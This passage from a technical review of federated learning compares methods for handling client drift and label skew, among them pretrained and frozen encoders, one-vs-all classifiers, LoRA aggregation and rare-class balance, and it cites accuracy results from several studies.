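Göksu and Pugeault found that MOON did much worse than FedAvg even on IID data, where MOON's own paper reported a difference of less than a point. A skewed broadcast model can't explain that gap, so the optimiser, the network or the choice of λ probably accounts for much of it. FedProto's ranking varies just as much between studies. Fang and colleagues found that it beat FedAvg by 16 points, but Dai and colleagues found that it did worse than isolated local training.

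Baek and colleagues, who had proposed none of these methods, found that correcting the classifier's softmax generally worked better than MOON. With MobileNetV2, FedRS and FedLC both beat MOON on every dataset at both α = 0.3 and α = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, FedRS reached 59.0%, FedLC 58.5% and MOON 47.5%. With the much larger ResNet-50, however, MOON beat FedLC on CIFAR-10 and narrowly beat both methods on CIFAR-100.

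## Training from a pretrained or frozen encoder

Clients can start from an encoder pretrained on a large public dataset instead of training one from scratch and trying to keep its embeddings from drifting. They can freeze the pretrained encoder and train only a classifier on top, or keep training some or all of the encoder on their own data.

### What freezing removes

A frozen encoder gives an image the same embedding on every client and in every round, because its parameters never change. Embedding drift is therefore zero by construction. Averaging also becomes simpler. For any embedding h and client weights v_k,

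(Σ_k v_k φ_kc) · h = Σ_k v_k (φ_kc · h)

so the averaged classifier's scores are exactly the average of the clients' scores. Clients can't cancel each other out by rotating their embedding spaces differently. Cross-entropy is also convex in the classifier's parameters, so a bad early round can't trap training in a worse minimum.

The classifier can still drift when the encoder is frozen, because clients keep pushing away the vectors of classes they lack. Yu and colleagues used FedAvg to train only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18. The model reached 63.6% accuracy on one split of CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on another. Both runs used the same encoder and the same pooled data, so the 11.6-point difference must come from the classifier's training. Central training reached 95.1%, but some of that lead may come from updating the whole network.

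Some classifiers avoid this drift too. A least-squares classifier has the closed form

(Σ_i h_i h_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_i h_i y_iᵀ

where y_i is a vector with a 1 for the example's class and zeros elsewhere. Each client can compute its part of both sums, and the totals don't depend on who holds which example. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026) uses the same property for classifiers built from class means and covariances. *AFL* (2024), which fits its classifier in closed form, scored 80.75% on CIFAR-10 under every label split tested, while FedAvg scored 60.5% at α = 0.05. The closed form isn't always the most accurate choice. On a milder split of CIFAR-100, an iterative method called FedDyn beat AFL by 61.1% to 58.6%. Nor does it correct global class imbalance, since the totals still contain more examples of the common classes.

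### Early studies of pretraining

In two studies from 2022 and 2023, clients trained the whole pretrained network. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared training from random and pretrained weights on two image and two text datasets. Pretraining recovered most of the accuracy lost to differences between clients, clearly narrowing the gap between IID and non-IID training. Zhao and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2018.

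*On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between federated and central training. This gap also includes any performance lost when federated training uses IID data. Each cell below shows the result from a random start, then from a pretrained one. The Cityscapes scores measure how well the model labels each pixel of a street scene, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

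| Dataset | FedAvg | Central training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 82.7 → 90.8 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 9.0 → 2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.3 | 42.4 → 50.3 | 47.5 → 52.9 | 5.1 → 2.6 |
| iNaturalist (species), 39 clients by location | 20.9 → 46.6 | 48.5 → 58.4 | 27.6 → 11.8 |
| iNaturalist, 136 clients by location | 12.2 → 45.6 | 48.5 → 58.4 | 36.3 → 12.8 |
| Cityscapes, 18 clients by city | 41.0 → 67.6 | 57.2 → 71.1 | 16.2 → 3.5 |

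Pretraining closed between half and nearly four-fifths of the gap and made the choice of federated method matter less. With ImageNet weights, FedProx, FedDyn and MOON performed about as well as plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10.

The two studies seem to disagree about why pretraining helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that clients' updates pointed in more similar directions with pretraining. Chen and colleagues found that local training still reduced accuracy on the global test set, and concluded that pretraining doesn't reduce client drift. Both can be true, because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, and a small change to its classifier can stop it from predicting the classes that a client lacks.

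Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of pretraining to the averaging step. FedAvg's ordinary average came closer in accuracy to the best weighted average they could find when training began from a pretrained model than when it began from random weights. Global models trained from the pretrained start with different amounts of skew also ended up in the same low-loss region, while those trained from the same random start ended up in separate regions.

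Pretraining may also reduce drift by making the loss smoother. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues measured a maximum curvature of 662 for the pretrained network and 4,843 for the randomly initialized one at the start of training. Curvature is a local estimate of L, and the drift term in the bound by Nair and colleagues grows with L². If the ratio held throughout training, that term would be about 54 times smaller for the pretrained network.

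### Embeddings that still move

When clients continue to train a pretrained encoder, its embeddings drift more than those of a frozen encoder but less than those of an encoder trained from random weights. Zhu and colleagues compared embeddings before and after averaging, using clients with different image styles. Averaging still changed the spread within classes and the match between embeddings and classifier when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, but less than when it started from random weights.

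This movement comes partly from the new classifier, whose vectors usually start at random, so its first gradients pull the embeddings in directions that have little to do with the classes. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which did not study federated learning, trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. On test data unlike the training data, this gave an average accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 59.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 66.2% for a frozen encoder. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that training in the same order reduced the distortion of embeddings when clients adapted a global model to their own data. Models with more distorted embeddings also lost more of their global performance.

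Clients can also freeze only part of the encoder. In *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025), where each client trained on a random tenth of its data, updating only part of a pretrained model raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.1% to 81.1% in one setting and from 81.4% to 85.5% in another. But freezing too much can hurt performance. Nguyen and colleagues found that, compared with training the whole model, training only the last layer was nearly as good on Stack Overflow text but much worse on CIFAR-10.

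### OvA-LP: a yes-or-no classifier for each class

In OvA-LP, Park and colleagues combine a frozen encoder with the separate yes-or-no classifiers described earlier. They divide drift into bias and variance. Local bias is the gap between a client's gradient and the global one, and global bias is the average of these gaps over clients. Variance is the random variation in gradients from batch to batch. They argue that freezing the encoder limits the bias caused by differences in appearance, and that separate classifiers remove the bias and extra variance caused by label skew.

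The definition of global bias misses much of the problem because it leaves out later local steps. The gaps cancel at the broadcast model when weighted by client size, and the average drifts only through those later steps.

Park and colleagues argue that the shared denominator in the softmax makes the gradients of different classes covary, and that this amplifies variance. But the total variance of a gradient is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, which doesn't include covariances between classes. Separate classifiers don't remove those covariances either. If every example has the same embedding h and all classifier vectors start at zero, the covariance between the gradients of classes c and j is −π_k(c)π_k(j)‖h‖² with either kind of classifier.

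Separate classifiers do change how long a client keeps pushing absent classes away. Suppose a client holds only class A, and the model gives its images a score of 5 for A and 0 for B. With a two-class softmax, B's probability is 0.007, so the client has almost stopped pushing φ_B away from these images. A separate classifier for B still gives a probability of 0.5, so the push is much stronger. The client therefore keeps training the model to reject B for these images, even after the model has learned that they are A. This may explain much of the gain, but the experiments don't isolate the effect.

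OvA-LP also trains in two stages. In the first round, clients train each class's classifier only on examples of that class, which pulls the classifier's vector towards the class mean. Later rounds add examples of other classes.

The main test used CIFAR-100, 100 clients and a frozen ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. The non-IID column averages three splits: one class per client, two classes per client and an extreme Dirichlet split. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to reach 95% of final accuracy with non-IID data.

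| Classifier on the frozen encoder | IID accuracy (%) | Non-IID accuracy (%) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.1 | 53.7 | 27 |
| Separate classifiers, one stage | 90.0 | 85.9 | 15 |
| Separate classifiers, two stages | 90.0 | 86.3 | 1 |

Replacing the softmax accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The two-stage schedule mainly saves rounds. (The softmax row implies that it kept 59.6% of its IID accuracy, slightly more than the 56.3% the paper reports elsewhere.)

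Park and colleagues also compared OvA-LP with two recent fine-tuning methods. FFT-MoE's accuracy fell from 96.4% on IID data to 9.8% on non-IID data, and PFPT's from 80.3% to 33.2%. The abstract swaps the two methods' results. The comparison is uneven because both methods used smaller encoders and PFPT had only ten clients active per round, while OvA-LP had all 100. OvA-LP converged more slowly when fewer clients took part.

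### A frozen DINOv3 encoder

In *Beyond Labels and Centralisation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Göksu (2026) froze DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, and compared two classifiers on top of it, a linear one and a small three-layer network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) at α = 0.3, with 5% of clients active per round.

| Clients | Client sizes | Linear classifier | Three-layer network |
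|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | – | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| 200 | Unequal | 69.6 | 93.0 |
| 200 | Equal | 84.0 | 93.3 |
| 2,000 | Unequal | 26.7 | 88.5 |
| 2,000 | Equal | 55.3 | 91.9 |

Göksu attributes the linear classifier's poor results to underfitting. The classifier beat the three-layer network in central training, so it isn't simply too inflexible. Federated training must have failed to find good weights for it. Client drift, too few updates or a poor learning rate could all explain this, especially with 2,000 clients, which average only 25 images each. Another reason the equal-sized splits are easier is that Göksu filled gaps in a client's data with copies of other clients' images.

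The three-layer network makes embedding drift possible again, because clients train its two hidden layers, which count as part of the encoder here. Göksu acknowledges that averaging these networks can misalign them when clients' data differ a lot. Even so, the network was far more accurate than the linear classifier, so eliminating embedding drift entirely isn't always worth making the classifier harder to train.

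With 200 clients and 1% participation, the frozen-encoder method reached 90.9%, compared with 53.0% for FedQuad, Göksu's earlier method. FedQuad trained its encoder from scratch, so pretraining probably explains most of the difference.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to fine-tune large models. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

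W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a constant. The product has rank at most r, which is much smaller than either dimension of W, so clients train and send far fewer parameters.

This creates a new problem for the server. If it averages the B and A matrices of two clients separately, the product of the averages is

¼(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)

The last two terms mix one client's B with the other's A and match neither client's update. *Dysco* (2026) identifies these cross-client terms as one way that differences between clients destabilise training. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) describes a related error. Rotating a client's B and A together leaves their product unchanged but changes the averages across clients. For example, if B_2 = −B_1 and A_2 = −A_1, the clients have made identical updates, yet both averages are zero.

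Averaging the products B_kA_k avoids this error, but each client still computes its update on its own skewed data. *FedSmoothLoRA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the products and then compresses the result back to rank r. The paper also reports that training with FedAvg and LoRA fluctuates sharply from round to round, which it attributes to each broadcast overwriting the LoRA matrices a client has just trained.

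FedSmoothLoRA lets each client resume roughly where its own local training stopped by adding back the difference between its last update and the server's average. This carries the client's drift into the next round, whereas an ordinary broadcast would reset it. On non-IID data, the method phases out this correction. It trained more smoothly than two earlier LoRA methods and outperformed existing ones on image classification and text generation.

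Training can fail to converge under heavy label skew. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) reports experiments on five text-classification tasks with three clients. At α = 0.1, an existing method, FedSA, failed to converge on most of the tasks, even after the researchers tuned its learning rate.

Embeddings can drift under LoRA because BA changes the encoder. For a layer with input x, the output changes by sBAx, which lies in a subspace of at most r dimensions. This limits the directions in which a client can move the output but not how far it moves, and different clients can use different directions. Dysco includes a step that adapts to such drift over several rounds.

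Most of this evidence concerns accuracy or predictions, so it is less clear how much the final embeddings drift. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) multiplied the parameter gap between federated and central training by the sensitivity of the model's scores. On CIFAR-10, this measure was smaller for LoRA than for a prompt-tuning method in every round evaluated. However, the measure bounds the change in predictions and doesn't separate the encoder's contribution from the classifier's.

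### Rare classes and unfamiliar images

Pretraining doesn't protect rare classes from global class imbalance. Hou, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that can classify images without further training by comparing them with text descriptions, in *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning*. During federated fine-tuning on long-tailed data, accuracy rose on common classes and fell on rare ones. Under severe imbalance, accuracy became less even across classes than before fine-tuning.

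This loss of balance grew as predictions moved away from the original model's. Both changed as training went on, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. The remedy, FedPuReL, uses the original predictions as a reference. Let g be the gradient for the client's task and a the gradient that would bring predictions back towards the original ones. If g · a is negative, the client replaces g with

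g − (g · a / ‖a‖²)a

This removes the part of the update that directly opposes the reference. It helps only if the reference is good for the rare classes.

Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee good results on rare classes either. *LIFT+* (2025), which didn't use federated learning, found that adding a trained classifier to frozen CLIP mainly helped common classes. On iNaturalist's 8,142 species, CLIP without further training could identify broad groups such as kingdoms but did poorly on individual species. If an encoder gives two species nearly the same embedding, preventing drift won't help a classifier tell them apart. Rare classes also did much worse than common ones when clients adapted the encoder with LoRA. In *CAPT* (2025), CLIP trained with LoRA and FedAvg scored 81.0% on common classes and 56.1% on rare ones.

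The benefit can also disappear when the task's images look unlike the pretraining images. On chest X-rays, Chen and colleagues' federated model reached 68.9% from random weights and 69.1% from ImageNet weights. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals raised the score to 74.8%, even though fractals also don't resemble X-rays.

Most of the strongest results come from CIFAR, whose everyday animals and vehicles also appear in ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so Chen and colleagues tested on it with an encoder trained on photographs of places. Private medical or industrial images may not closely resemble any public dataset, and a frozen encoder can't adapt to them.
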